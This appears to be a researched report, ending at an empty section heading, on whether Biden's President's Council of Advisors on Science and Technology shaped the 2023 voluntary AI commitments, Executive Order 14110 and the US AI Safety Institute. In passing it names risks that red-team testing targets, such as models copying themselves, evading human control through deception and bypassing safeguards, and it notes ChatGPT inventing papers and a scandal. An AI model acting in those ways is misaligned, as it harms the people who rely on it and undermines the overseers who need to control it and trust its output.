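# PCAST, the 2023 AI executive order and the Biden administration's AI safety policy

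## The council and the three safety measures of 2023

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a committee, mostly of outside scientists and executives, that advises the president of the United States. In 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, it studied generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or other output after training on large data sets. The Biden administration also took three steps on AI safety in 2023. It obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July, issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and announced a US AI Safety Institute on 1 November. The council may have helped to shape this safety policy, or it may have worked mainly on what AI could do for scientific research while other people in the government wrote the policy. The two roles are easy to confuse because the president's science adviser co-chaired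 the council and several of its members worked for companies that signed the commitments.

### The council

Biden created his council a week after taking office, through *Executive Order 14007* (2021). He gave it an advisory role on subjects from education and energy to national and homeland security. Members could answer requests from the president or his science adviser, ask agencies for information and form subcommittees, but they could not write rules or instruct agencies. They served without pay, and the Department of Energy provided funding and administrative support.

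Executive Order 14007 allowed the council 26 members. Biden raised the limit to 32 in September 2021, through the White House's *Executive Order 14044* (2021), and named 30 people nine days later. The White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021) described the council as the only body of outside advisers charged with recommending science and technology policy. By April 2024 it had 28 members, listed in PCAST's report on AI, *Supercharging Research* (2024). Most held university posts. Four were senior figures at Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Google Cloud, and all four sat on the working group that prepared the report. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia also signed the voluntary commitments, but we can't infer from this overlap whether the council was involved in them.

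The council considered its reports in public. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that it livestreamed its 23 April 2024 meeting on the AI report. PCAST's *Agenda* (2024) for the meeting set aside 55 minutes for discussion and approval and ten for public comment. The report came out six days later.

The council had three co-chairs: Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology; Maria Zuber, a geophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Arati Prabhakar, the only federal official among the 28 members. Prabhakar directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and was the president's science adviser, a job that made her a co-chair under Executive Order 14007.

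As head of OSTP, Prabhakar also had duties separate from the council's. Executive Order 14110 later gave her office 180 days to write a framework on the sale of synthetic DNA. The provision lists the cabinet secretaries and other officials she had to consult, and the council is not among them. So she may well have been doing her OSTP job when she worked on AI safety, and her involvement alone is weak evidence that the council's advice reached anyone.

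OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles for protecting the public from harm by automated systems, in October 2022. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST (2023) described the framework as a voluntary resource for organisations managing the risks of their AI systems. The council cited both documents in the letter that opens its 2024 report.

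### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to pledges on AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight pledges.

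The most detailed concerns red-teaming, which means structured testing that tries to find flaws and dangerous behaviour in a system. The companies promised to test major new models before release, using their own staff and outside experts, and to look at specific dangers:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems
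- a model's capacity to copy itself
- bias and discrimination

They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards with one another and with governments. They agreed to restrict access to unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief would need to run it. Only employees whose jobs required it would have access to the weights. Outsiders would be able to report weaknesses through bounty or prize programs.

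The companies pledged to develop watermarks for AI-made audio and visual content, or provenance systems that show where it came from. This pledge did not cover AI-written text. The remaining pledges were to report publicly on what each model could and could not do, research societal risks, and use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The last of these overlaps with the council's own subject, but it takes up one short paragraph at the end of a document otherwise about risk.

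The commitments were limited in scope and had no legal force. Pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, among others. A company could therefore sign in July without changing how it handled any product it already sold. The document sets no penalty and names no enforcer, and the companies intended their pledges to last only until regulation on the same issues took effect. The text calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Biden said in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that managing the risk would take new laws, regulations and oversight.

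Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, and describes the pledges as a bridge to government action. An executive order was already in preparation. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, even if other companies already had stronger ones. The change made sense for this group, because a firm well behind the leaders could have signed the July version without ever building a model it covered. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

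### The order's safety provisions

According to the White House transcript, Biden told the council at a meeting in San Francisco on 27 September 2023 that he would take executive action on AI that fall. He signed the order on 30 October. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can place duties on private companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. Most of the safety provisions in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which make up section 4, are therefore instructions to officials, with deadlines. The order's one request to the council, for a report on AI in research, is in section 5, which covers innovation.

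Much of section 4 depends on the term "dual-use foundation model". A model qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which a model learns from raw data without human labels
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters
- it is useful across a wide range of contexts
- it performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety

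The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model with a dangerous ability met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for users.

The reporting duty was the part of section 4 that affected AI developers most directly. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Within 90 days, the Commerce Secretary had to require companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or showed an intent to, to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total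 computing power.

The definition is hard to apply before a model exists, since dangerous abilities show up only in testing. The order therefore set a stopgap based on computing power, which a developer can estimate in advance. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A cluster met the threshold if it was in one data centre, had fast internal networking and had a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

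The reporting provision required companies to disclose information, but not to pass a test or obtain permission before releasing a model. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) states that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, training plans and large clusters, and that the department had proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly.

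**NIST and red-teaming.** The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developers to run red-team tests, above all on dual-use foundation models. NIST also had to extend its Risk Management Framework to generative AI and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Companies would eventually report their results on tests based on NIST's guidance. Until then, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. Those subjects closely match the ones seven companies had promised to test for in the July commitments.

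**Biological risk.** The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had to recommend to the president how to oversee the models concerned. The Secretary of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a body outside the government. In the most concrete measure, OSTP was to write a framework encouraging companies that sell made-to-order DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and the sequences they request. The framework was voluntary for sellers, but federal agencies that fund life-science research then had to require the researchers they funded to buy only from sellers who followed it. This put commercial pressure on sellers without a new law.

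The order set a slow schedule for **synthetic content**. Commerce had 240 days to report on methods for tracking the provenance of content, labelling it (by watermark, for example) and detecting AI-made material. It then had 180 days to turn the report into guidance, and the Office of Management and Budget had another 180 to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they published. If each office had used all its time, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after the order was revoked. The section did not require AI companies to label content, so the voluntary pledge on watermarks was still the commitment that applied to them.

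Other parts of section 4 started a consultation on models whose weights anyone can download and work on a national security memorandum. The order also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, with experts from industry, universities and government, to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. On that subject, at least, Biden created a separate group of advisers rather than using the council.

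### The AI Safety Institute

Section 4 of the order assigns its testing work to NIST and does not mention an institute. The Commerce Department announced one on 1 November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at an international summit on AI safety in Britain. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would sit within NIST and support the tasks the order had given the department. The institute, which had no regulatory powers, would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-made content, provide environments for researchers to study emerging risks, and evaluate the most advanced models.

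The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy aide who had worked on the order, as the institute's director. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on NIST's Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. In February 2024 the department launched a consortium to help the institute write guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluation and watermarking. The department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* reports that it began with more than 200 members, including companies, universities, civil society groups and state and local governments. By October it had about 280.

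The institute had released draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models for public comment by 26 July 2024, when the order's 270-day deadlines fell due. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that agencies had met all of those deadlines.

A month later, on 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, study their capabilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. Like the previous year's commitments, they depended on the companies'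 willingness to take part.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute then carried out two joint evaluations with the British AI Safety Institute. The U.S. institute's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the first, of a model that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The second was of OpenAI's o1. The two institutes ran separate tests of cyber capabilities, biological capabilities, and software and AI development, and compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The U.S. institute reported that OpenAI received the findings before the public release. In October 2024 a national security memorandum also made the U.S. institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models.

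### Timeline

- **October 2022:** OSTP publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- **January 2023:** NIST releases its AI Risk Management Framework.
- **May 2023:** The council launches its working group on generative AI.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make the first voluntary commitments.
- **12 September 2023:** Eight more companies sign.
- **27 September 2023:** Biden meets the council in San Francisco.
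- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** Commerce announces the AI Safety Institute.
- **29 April 2024:** The council releases its report on AI and research.
- **26 July 2024:** The White House announces Apple as the sixteenth signatory.
- **29 August 2024:** The institute announces its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.

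## The case that the council helped shape safety policy

The case for influence rests on what the council did in 2023. Members met the president in April to discuss AI's risks, more than three months before any company signed the voluntary commitments. In May they launched a working group whose stated aims included safe deployment. It began with deepfakes, which the commitments and the order both later covered. Members met the president again in September, while his staff were preparing the order. On this reading, the council helped the administration work out its approach to AI safety, even though other people wrote the documents.

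### Biden's meetings in April and June

Biden met the council in the State Dining Room of the White House on 4 April 2023 and began with a few minutes of public remarks. Biden (2023) said in *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science* that tech companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before making them public. He compared AI with social media, which he thought had already harmed young people because it lacked safeguards, and he named privacy, bias and disinformation among the subjects for discussion. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, Biden answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

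The discussion itself was private. According to MeriTalk's *Biden’s Meeting With PCAST Keys on AI Tech*, the White House described it as focused on the risks and opportunities of AI for individuals, society and national security. Ambrose's (2023) article for the American Institute of Physics, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, presents it as a briefing of the president by his advisers, but its only evidence about the discussion is what Biden said beforehand.

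The April meeting is the best evidence for early influence. Biden's point about safety before release became a pledge in July, when seven companies agreed to test major new models before releasing them. But he made the point before the discussion started, so he can't have taken it from anything the members told him that afternoon. The council discussed the meeting again in a closed session in May, but the minutes give no details.

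On 20 June Biden met a different group of AI experts in San Francisco. In opening remarks that the White House published, he counted the council among the people he had consulted on AI's risks. He named it first, but he was going in order of date, so its place at the top is not strong evidence of its influence. He then named the chief executives of leading AI companies, whom he and Vice President Harris had met in May. Harris was to meet civil rights and consumer groups in July. Biden also said that he and Harris had used the May meeting to stress the companies' responsibility for safety before release. The White House could therefore put that principle to the companies directly, without going through the council.

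### The working group

PCAST announced its working group on generative AI on 13 May 2023. The leaders were Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University. Three more members came from universities: Jon Levin, dean of Stanford's business school, the physicist Saul Perlmutter and the computer scientist William Press. The other four worked for technology companies:

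- **Eric Horvitz**, chief scientific officer of Microsoft, which signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023
- **Phil Venables**, chief information security officer of Google Cloud (Google also signed in July)
- **Bill Dally**, chief scientist of Nvidia, which signed in September
- **Lisa Su**, chief executive of AMD, which is not among the sixteen signatories

Three of the companies that signed therefore had a senior employee in the group who could have carried ideas between the council and their employer. Venables's job was closely related to the pledge to protect model weights from theft. But five of the seven companies that signed in July (Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI) had nobody on the council, so companies didn't need a seat there to take part. AMD had a seat but didn't sign.

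The group's stated aim fits the case for influence better. In the launch notice, PCAST said the group would assess opportunities and risks and advise on how to have generative AI "developed and deployed as equitably, responsibly, and safely as possible". The group would consult experts over the year and make recommendations to the president. The notice lists disinformation, impersonation, polarisation, bias, and violations of privacy and intellectual property as possible harms. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or systems that evade human control, which became the order's three examples of serious risk from a dual-use foundation model.

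PCAST invited members of the public to send in up to five pages of ideas by 1 August, and it especially wanted answers to five questions:

- How can people get reliable access to trustworthy information, and know that a piece of media really comes from its claimed source?
- How should society deal with malicious actors who use AI to manipulate what citizens believe?
- Which technologies, policies and infrastructure could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
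- How can the public's contact with elected representatives survive a flood of AI-generated noise?
- How can everyone, including political and scientific leaders, learn to spot AI-generated misinformation, impersonation and manipulation?

All five are about disinformation, authenticity or democratic debate. This was deliberate. Tao wrote in his announcement, reproduced in the forum post *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*, that the group's "initial focus" was on countering disinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) without sacrificing free speech or public engagement with elected officials, and that it might ask about other aspects of generative AI later. The person who posted the announcement noted that the project didn't seem to be specifically about existential risk, "but maybe it will come up?"

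The group's focus on deepfakes is its closest match with actual policy. The July commitments included a pledge on watermarks and provenance, and the order had a section on synthetic content. Both dealt with the problem in the group's first question, how to tell where a piece of media came from. The group's questions match the rest of the safety policy poorly, since none of the five touches on red-teaming, the security of model weights or biological risk.

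The launch notice also directed readers to three formal requests for comment from federal agencies, including one from OSTP on national priorities for AI and one from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration on how to hold AI systems accountable. The council was therefore only one of several offices that people could write to if they wanted to influence AI policy in the summer of 2023.

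### The panels of 19 May

The working group's first public event was a pair of panels at the council's meeting in San Diego, six days after the launch. PCAST's *2023 Meetings* shows that the San Diego meeting was the only one of the council's six public meetings that year with AI on the agenda. Prabhakar missed it because she was in Japan for the G7 summit.

The speakers on the first panel, about AI in science, were Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology and Nvidia, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. According to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), they spoke mostly about applications. Hassabis said that scientists should be bold with AI but use it responsibly, and that ethics and safety had been central to his company's work since 2010. Li warned that AI was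 already amplifying human biases and that industry was coming to dominate both research and the hiring of researchers.

Anandkumar described a language model that her team had trained on all known viral and bacterial genomes. It had predicted coronavirus variants, some of which had since emerged, and she presented it as a tool for developing vaccines and drugs. The minutes contain nothing about possible misuse of such a model. Five months later, the order set its lowest reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

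The second panel, on AI's effects on society, said much more about risk. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, said that ChatGPT cited papers that did not exist and had once invented a sexual harassment scandal about a law professor. He wanted researchers to work out how to evaluate generative models, because the measures used for older kinds of machine learning did not work for them, and how to identify when an algorithm was failing. Of the speakers' proposals that morning, his was the closest to the testing work that the order later gave to NIST.

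Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried that AI would automate jobs without creating new tasks for the workers who lost them. He also described a feedback loop in which errors and biases in models' output end up online, and developers then train the next models on that text. He suggested that models should give reliability scores with accurate sources, and that two models might check each other's output. He thought it would take "a significant regulatory shock" to change the industry's direction.

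Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, spoke about threats to democracy. In her experiments, most people could not tell AI-written text from human writing. To study whether AI could create a false impression of public support, she and her colleagues had also used an earlier language model to write letters about guns, health and schools, which they sent to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. The working group's fourth question was about this problem. Kreps considered current safeguards insufficient, although she thought OpenAI was doing as well as it could. She advised voters and politicians to have more direct contact, for example by phone.

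Arnold and Zuber chaired the question sessions that followed the two panels. The minutes do not record what the members asked, so it is hard to know which of these warnings they took seriously. At the end Arnold thanked the speakers for reminding the council that any discussion of AI should centre on people. The council had heard about the risks of AI, and the case for regulating it, two months before the first voluntary commitments, but the minutes do not show that members passed this on to the people negotiating with the companies.

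### What the public asked for

Several advocacy groups saw the working group as a serious way to influence policy. The day after the launch notice, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the council to respond meaningfully to the proposals it received. CAIDP's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and Generative AI* quotes the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs bodies like the council. Under the act, when a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the president or a delegate has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about it, or why it will do nothing. If the council had published recommendations on deepfakes, the White House would have had to respond to them.

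The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wrote its *Comments to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Working Group* (2023) on 31 July, ten days after the first commitments. The group welcomed the commitments as a useful step and urged the council to recommend that developers of AI for high-risk settings disclose how they design their systems, submit them to independent testing and share the results with the public, where privacy and safety allowed. It also wanted the government to equip important institutions to identify and debunk manipulated content that threatened elections, public health or national security.

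The Center supported watermarks but pointed out that people who wanted to deceive others could switch to open-source generators without watermarks, or run AI-written text through paraphrasing software to remove the mark. The Center opposed any law that required provenance labels, because some people who post lawful images lack the tools to label them, and others would be in danger if someone traced their work.

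Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, wanted far stronger measures. In *Comments to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Working Group*, its president, Weissman, argued that the threats to democracy and social trust justified an extended pause in developing and deploying generative AI. Since he thought a pause unlikely, he asked for a ban on deepfakes in elections, licences for organisations that operate large language models, and a law requiring labels on all AI-generated content, including text. He also opposed new barriers to commenting on government rules, because they might deter real people more than anyone using AI to flood the process.

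The White House did not adopt the compulsory labels or licences that Public Citizen wanted. The Center's request for independent testing was closer to the July commitments, in which companies agreed to use outside experts for red-teaming. The companies agreed to this before the Center wrote to the council, so the submission can't have been the cause.

### The experts and the missing recommendation

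The working group seems to have made some progress on its deepfake project. PCAST's 2024 report on AI in scientific research ends with a list of 18 outside experts the council had consulted, at least five of whom specialized in media authenticity or deepfakes. Andy Parsons ran Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry effort to let photographers attach a record of origin and edits to their images. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to detect manipulated media, and Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, had written about the legal problems of deepfakes. The other two were Andrew Jenks of Microsoft and Jatin Aythora of the BBC. Both organizations helped found a technical standard for content provenance.

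A group that had only studied AI for research would have had little reason to talk to all five. This group most likely consulted them in 2023 for its original project, and their names stayed on the report's list, though the list gives no dates.

The list also includes Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI; Justin Vail, who advised the president on democracy and civic participation; and three OSTP officials. The slides PCAST used to present the report in April 2024 add a fourth person from OSTP, Alan Mislove. Apart from Prabhakar's double role, Buchanan is the most direct link between the working group and the people responsible for AI policy in the White House. But PCAST thanked him for sharing his expertise with the council, and the case for influence depends on the council having advised him. He may well have heard the group's ideas in return, but the report doesn't describe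 the conversations.

The biggest gap in the case is that the deepfake work led to no known published recommendation. PCAST's *Documents & Reports* lists 19 of the council's reports, letters and statements from August 2022 to January 2025. Only the April 2024 report has AI in its title, and no title mentions disinformation or deepfakes. Another document, such as the report on cyber-physical resilience, might include a passage on AI safety. The council could also have advised Biden privately, or Prabhakar could have taken members' ideas back to her office. Both are plausible, but they leave nothing to compare with the text of the commitments or the order.

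The council's own account of its AI work is modest. In *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (2025), PCAST's farewell letter to Biden, members wrote that they had "particularly enjoyed our discussions with you about AI" and had provided a report on AI's risks and opportunities. They described the executive order as his administration's achievement. Elsewhere in the letter, they wrote that their recommendations on semiconductors and biomanufacturing had led to prototyping hubs, and that the Department of Homeland Security was advancing goals from their report on cyber-physical resilience. They made no such claim about AI safety, although a farewell letter would have been a natural place for one.

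### The September meeting

Biden met with the council on 27 September 2023, less than five weeks before he signed the order. *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023* (Collins, 2023) lists fourteen participants besides the president, including five of the working group's original nine members: Tao, Greene, Horvitz, Levin and Perlmutter. Horvitz was the only one of the group's four technology executives to attend.

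Biden spoke for nine minutes before reporters left the room. According to the White House transcript, he told the council that AI posed a "profound risk" if the country handled it badly. He said that 15 companies had begun to carry out their voluntary commitments, including independent safety testing and watermarking, and that he would take executive action that fall. Then he asked to hear from the members.

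The private discussion with Biden was an obvious chance for the council to give any advice it had for the order. Both leaders of the working group attended, eight weeks after their deadline for public submissions on deepfakes. The council added a summary of the discussion to the minutes of its September public meeting, *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023). Members talked with Biden about their report on patient safety and then about AI in scientific research: predicting extreme weather, designing new materials and understanding the origins of the universe. The summary does not mention deepfakes, safety testing or the coming order. It is only a few sentences long and could have left out an exchange about risk, though all three co-chairs certified the minutes as accurate and complete.

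## The case that the council worked mainly on AI for science

Executive Order 14110 gave the council a single task, which was to write a report on AI in scientific research. The council delivered it in April 2024 as *Supercharging Research*. *Supercharging Research* is mostly about how AI could speed up discovery and what scientists would need for that, and it says that other offices were dealing with AI's wider effects. The instruction and the report give little reason to connect the council with the voluntary commitments, the reporting rules for large models or the AI Safety Institute.

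### The order's instruction

Section 5.2(h) of the White House's order gave the council 180 days to submit and publish a report on AI's potential role "in research aimed at tackling major societal and global challenges". The report had to discuss what might hinder the effective use of AI in research and what practices were needed "to ensure that AI is used responsibly for research". Both subjects concern scientists who use AI. The order did not direct the council to address how to test a powerful model before release or which models the government should monitor.

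The other tasks in Section 5.2, which is headed "Promoting Innovation", include a pilot program of shared computing for researchers, training for 500 new scientists by 2025, guidance on patents for inventions made with AI, and a report on AI and the electricity grid. The heading is weak evidence by itself, since some of the tasks under it also deal with risk, such as the theft of AI developers' intellectual property. But once the council's report was finished, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) also grouped it with the benefits of AI, under "Harnessing AI for Good", next to new tools for clean energy. A separate list covers safety and security and includes the framework for screening DNA orders, draft guidance from NIST and the launch of the 22-member AI Safety and Security Board.

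The 180-day deadline fell on Saturday 27 April 2024, according to the law firm Mintz's *Federal Agencies Take Sweeping Action* (2024). The council approved the report on Tuesday 23 April and published it on Monday 29 April, but the White House counted the task as done on time.

### Seven fields of science

The longest part of the report covers seven areas: materials, semiconductor design, climate and extreme weather, fundamental physics, the social sciences, basic biology, and applications of biology in farming and medicine. For each, the council described what was holding researchers back and how AI might help.

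Weather is a good example. Conventional models cover the Earth with a grid and simulate each point over many small time steps. The US National Weather Service's global model runs four times a day at a resolution of about 13 km, which is too coarse to show how a storm will affect one town. A newer climate model from the Department of Energy could run at 3 km, but would need weeks of supercomputer time to simulate one possible version of the next ten years.

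PCAST described a way around this, called downscaling. Researchers train an AI model on detailed local weather and climate data. They then run a coarse simulation of the whole climate, which takes little computing power, and use the AI model to fill in local detail, down to 1 km or less. The trained model works thousands of times faster than a traditional simulation, so researchers can generate hundreds or thousands of possible futures and see how often a cyclone or storm surge strikes a given place. A town could use the results to write building codes or plan for emergencies. The council predicted that being caught off guard by extreme weather would "become a thing of the past", though it still wanted conventional models to supply the starting data and check the AI's output.

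The materials section deals partly with superconductors, which carry electricity with little or no loss. MRI machines depend on them, but the practical ones are expensive and work only at extremely low temperatures. Scientists have found essentially all of them by trial and error, because there are far too many possible combinations of ingredients to test them all. The council thought AI could find patterns in data on known materials and predict the properties of untested ones, such as the temperature at which they become superconducting, so that laboratories could skip the poor candidates. It thought AI could also use manufacturing data to rule out materials that would be too expensive to make.

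Companies had already used AI to design millions of new materials, and nearly half a million of them looked stable enough to try making. But according to PCAST's minutes of the April meeting, Greene said that nobody in her field, correlated electron materials, believed DeepMind's discoveries would help to identify new materials. Tao added that laboratory experiments were the final test.

### The five recommendations

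The council paired each of its five findings with a recommendation:

| Finding | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Many researchers lack access to advanced models | Expand shared computing power, models and data |
| Leading research needs high-quality data | Give approved researchers secure access to more federal data, with privacy protections |
| AI creates openings for universities, companies and government to work together | Fund basic and applied research that brings them together |
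| Without benchmarks, validation and responsible practices, AI can produce unreliable results that harm a field | Adopt principles of responsible AI use at every stage of research |
| The best results need both AI and human expertise | Encourage new ways for scientists to work with AI assistants |

The council's first recommendation, and the only one with a dollar figure, was that the government fully fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program to give researchers shared computing power, data and models. A federal task force had estimated that NAIRR would need about $500 million a year for six years, or $3 billion in total. The National Science Foundation launched a small pilot in January 2024, but NAIRR still had no dedicated funding when the council wrote its report. Tao told the other members that the pilot ran on donated resources. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, warned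 that the United States could lose its lead in AI research through underinvestment, and noted that India had just announced $1.2 billion for national AI infrastructure.

The council argued for NAIRR mainly on the grounds that it would improve the health of science. A few companies controlled the largest models, so other researchers often could not check or adapt work that used them. The council also feared an "AI monoculture", in which everyone relied on a few suppliers or designs and missed better answers that other approaches might have found.

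### The scope statement and the April vote

In the report's introduction, PCAST left several topics to "other reports and actions mandated by the Executive Order", including national security and critical infrastructure, labour markets, the authenticity of images and video, intellectual property, education and criminal justice.

The item on authenticity is the most revealing, because disinformation and deepfakes had been the working group's first project in 2023. The case for the council's influence relies heavily on the overlap between that project and the executive order. By April 2024 the same group, with one new member from the manufacturer 3M, regarded the subject as someone else's responsibility. PCAST's slides for the meeting describe AI's impacts outside research as "beyond the scope of this report", and Tao made the same point when he presented the report.

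According to the minutes, Prabhakar opened the session by saying that the council had met Biden in 2023 to discuss how AI was transforming research, and that the White House had taken several actions over the year, culminating in the order. The minutes don't record her crediting the council with any part in those actions. She co-chaired the council and ran OSTP, so she would have known if it had contributed, and this was an easy occasion to say so. However, her description of the meeting with Biden fits the one in September 2023 better than the one in April, which the White House had said was about both the risks and the opportunities of AI.

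At an hour-long public meeting, members asked how to keep open-source resources secure, how to avoid bias when AI informs public policy, and how universities without much computing power could take part. They then voted unanimously to accept the report. McKenzie (2024), in *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*, covered the vote for the American Institute of Physics and treated the report as a document about research. But she also highlighted the proposal that scientists who receive federal grants should explain how they will use AI responsibly.

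PCAST's members described their work similarly in their farewell letter to Biden. They listed "harnessing artificial intelligence" among the subjects they had worked on, and listed national security separately.

All of this is strong evidence about the council's job after October 2023, but much weaker evidence about the months before, because the order had limited the report to research. The council could have advised Biden on safety in private and still written the same report.

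### What the report contains on safety

In the report's opening letter, council members warned that bad actors could easily use powerful AI for malicious purposes, and in the introduction they called AI a dual-use technology, meaning it can be used for good or harm. But they thought that other countries would develop AI for science whatever the United States did, and that the best way to reduce the risks was to lead in setting norms. They wrote that "the greater risk" would be to miss the chance to lead. The more specific passages on safety cover four subjects.

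The council recommended that federal funding agencies consider requiring researchers who use AI to submit a plan for using it responsibly. The plan would assess risks such as bias, leaks of sensitive information, results that nobody can reproduce, and harmful applications, and explain how the researchers would reduce them, in particular how people would supervise any automated process. Many agencies already require a data management plan, which could serve as a model. To limit the paperwork, agencies could list the main risks and suggest ways to deal with them.

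The council recommended that the National Science Foundation and NIST continue to support research on trustworthy AI, including standard tests of a model's accuracy, reproducibility, fairness, resilience and explainability. It also wanted tools that could distinguish synthetic data from real data, because it worried that unlabelled synthetic data would contaminate later research, a different problem from deepfakes that deceive the public.

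**Biological threats.** AI can now help to design proteins, and the council warned that people could use it to create new toxins or make infectious diseases more virulent, by accident or on purpose. It called for best practices in screening, monitoring and rapid response. This passage is the closest the report comes to the order's section on safety, but it is a single paragraph in the chapter on biology. The council did not name an agency to do the work, and none of its five recommendations includes biological screening. At the April meeting, Horvitz said that OSTP, the National Security Council and NIST would give input on new screening tools for DNA synthesis. The White House announced OSTP's screening framework on the day the council's report came out.

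**Dual-use research.** The council wrote that some research would need closer monitoring, regulation and supervision, such as gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other pathogen new or stronger abilities. It added in a footnote that the general public should not necessarily have access to AI-assisted advances in such work. The recommendations don't mention this either.

The report has very little on the three safety measures of 2023. It cites the order many times, mostly as the source of the council's task or as an example of what the government was already doing. The main text mentions the AI Safety Institute once, saying that the institute and its consortium will bring experts together to work on AI safety. A footnote to the recommendation on responsible use mentions the consortium again. The council gave no advice on what the institute should test, how much money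 it needed or what powers it should have.

The report contains nothing about the voluntary commitments, although three members of the working group worked for companies that had signed them. It also contains nothing about red-teaming, even though the order defines the term and relies on it. On open models, the council's priorities were nearly the reverse of those in the commitments. The companies had promised to guard the weights of their unreleased models, while the council wanted scientists to share models and weights responsibly where they could, so that others could check their work. The positions are compatible because they concern different models, but the council was trying to solve a different problem.

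The report also does not discuss loss of control, the danger that an AI system might escape human oversight, although this was one of the order's three examples of serious risk. The closest passage is about science fiction, where AI often acts as an independent being and replaces people. The council said it did not envision this future, and its reasons concerned the quality of the science.

### The council's view of what AI could do

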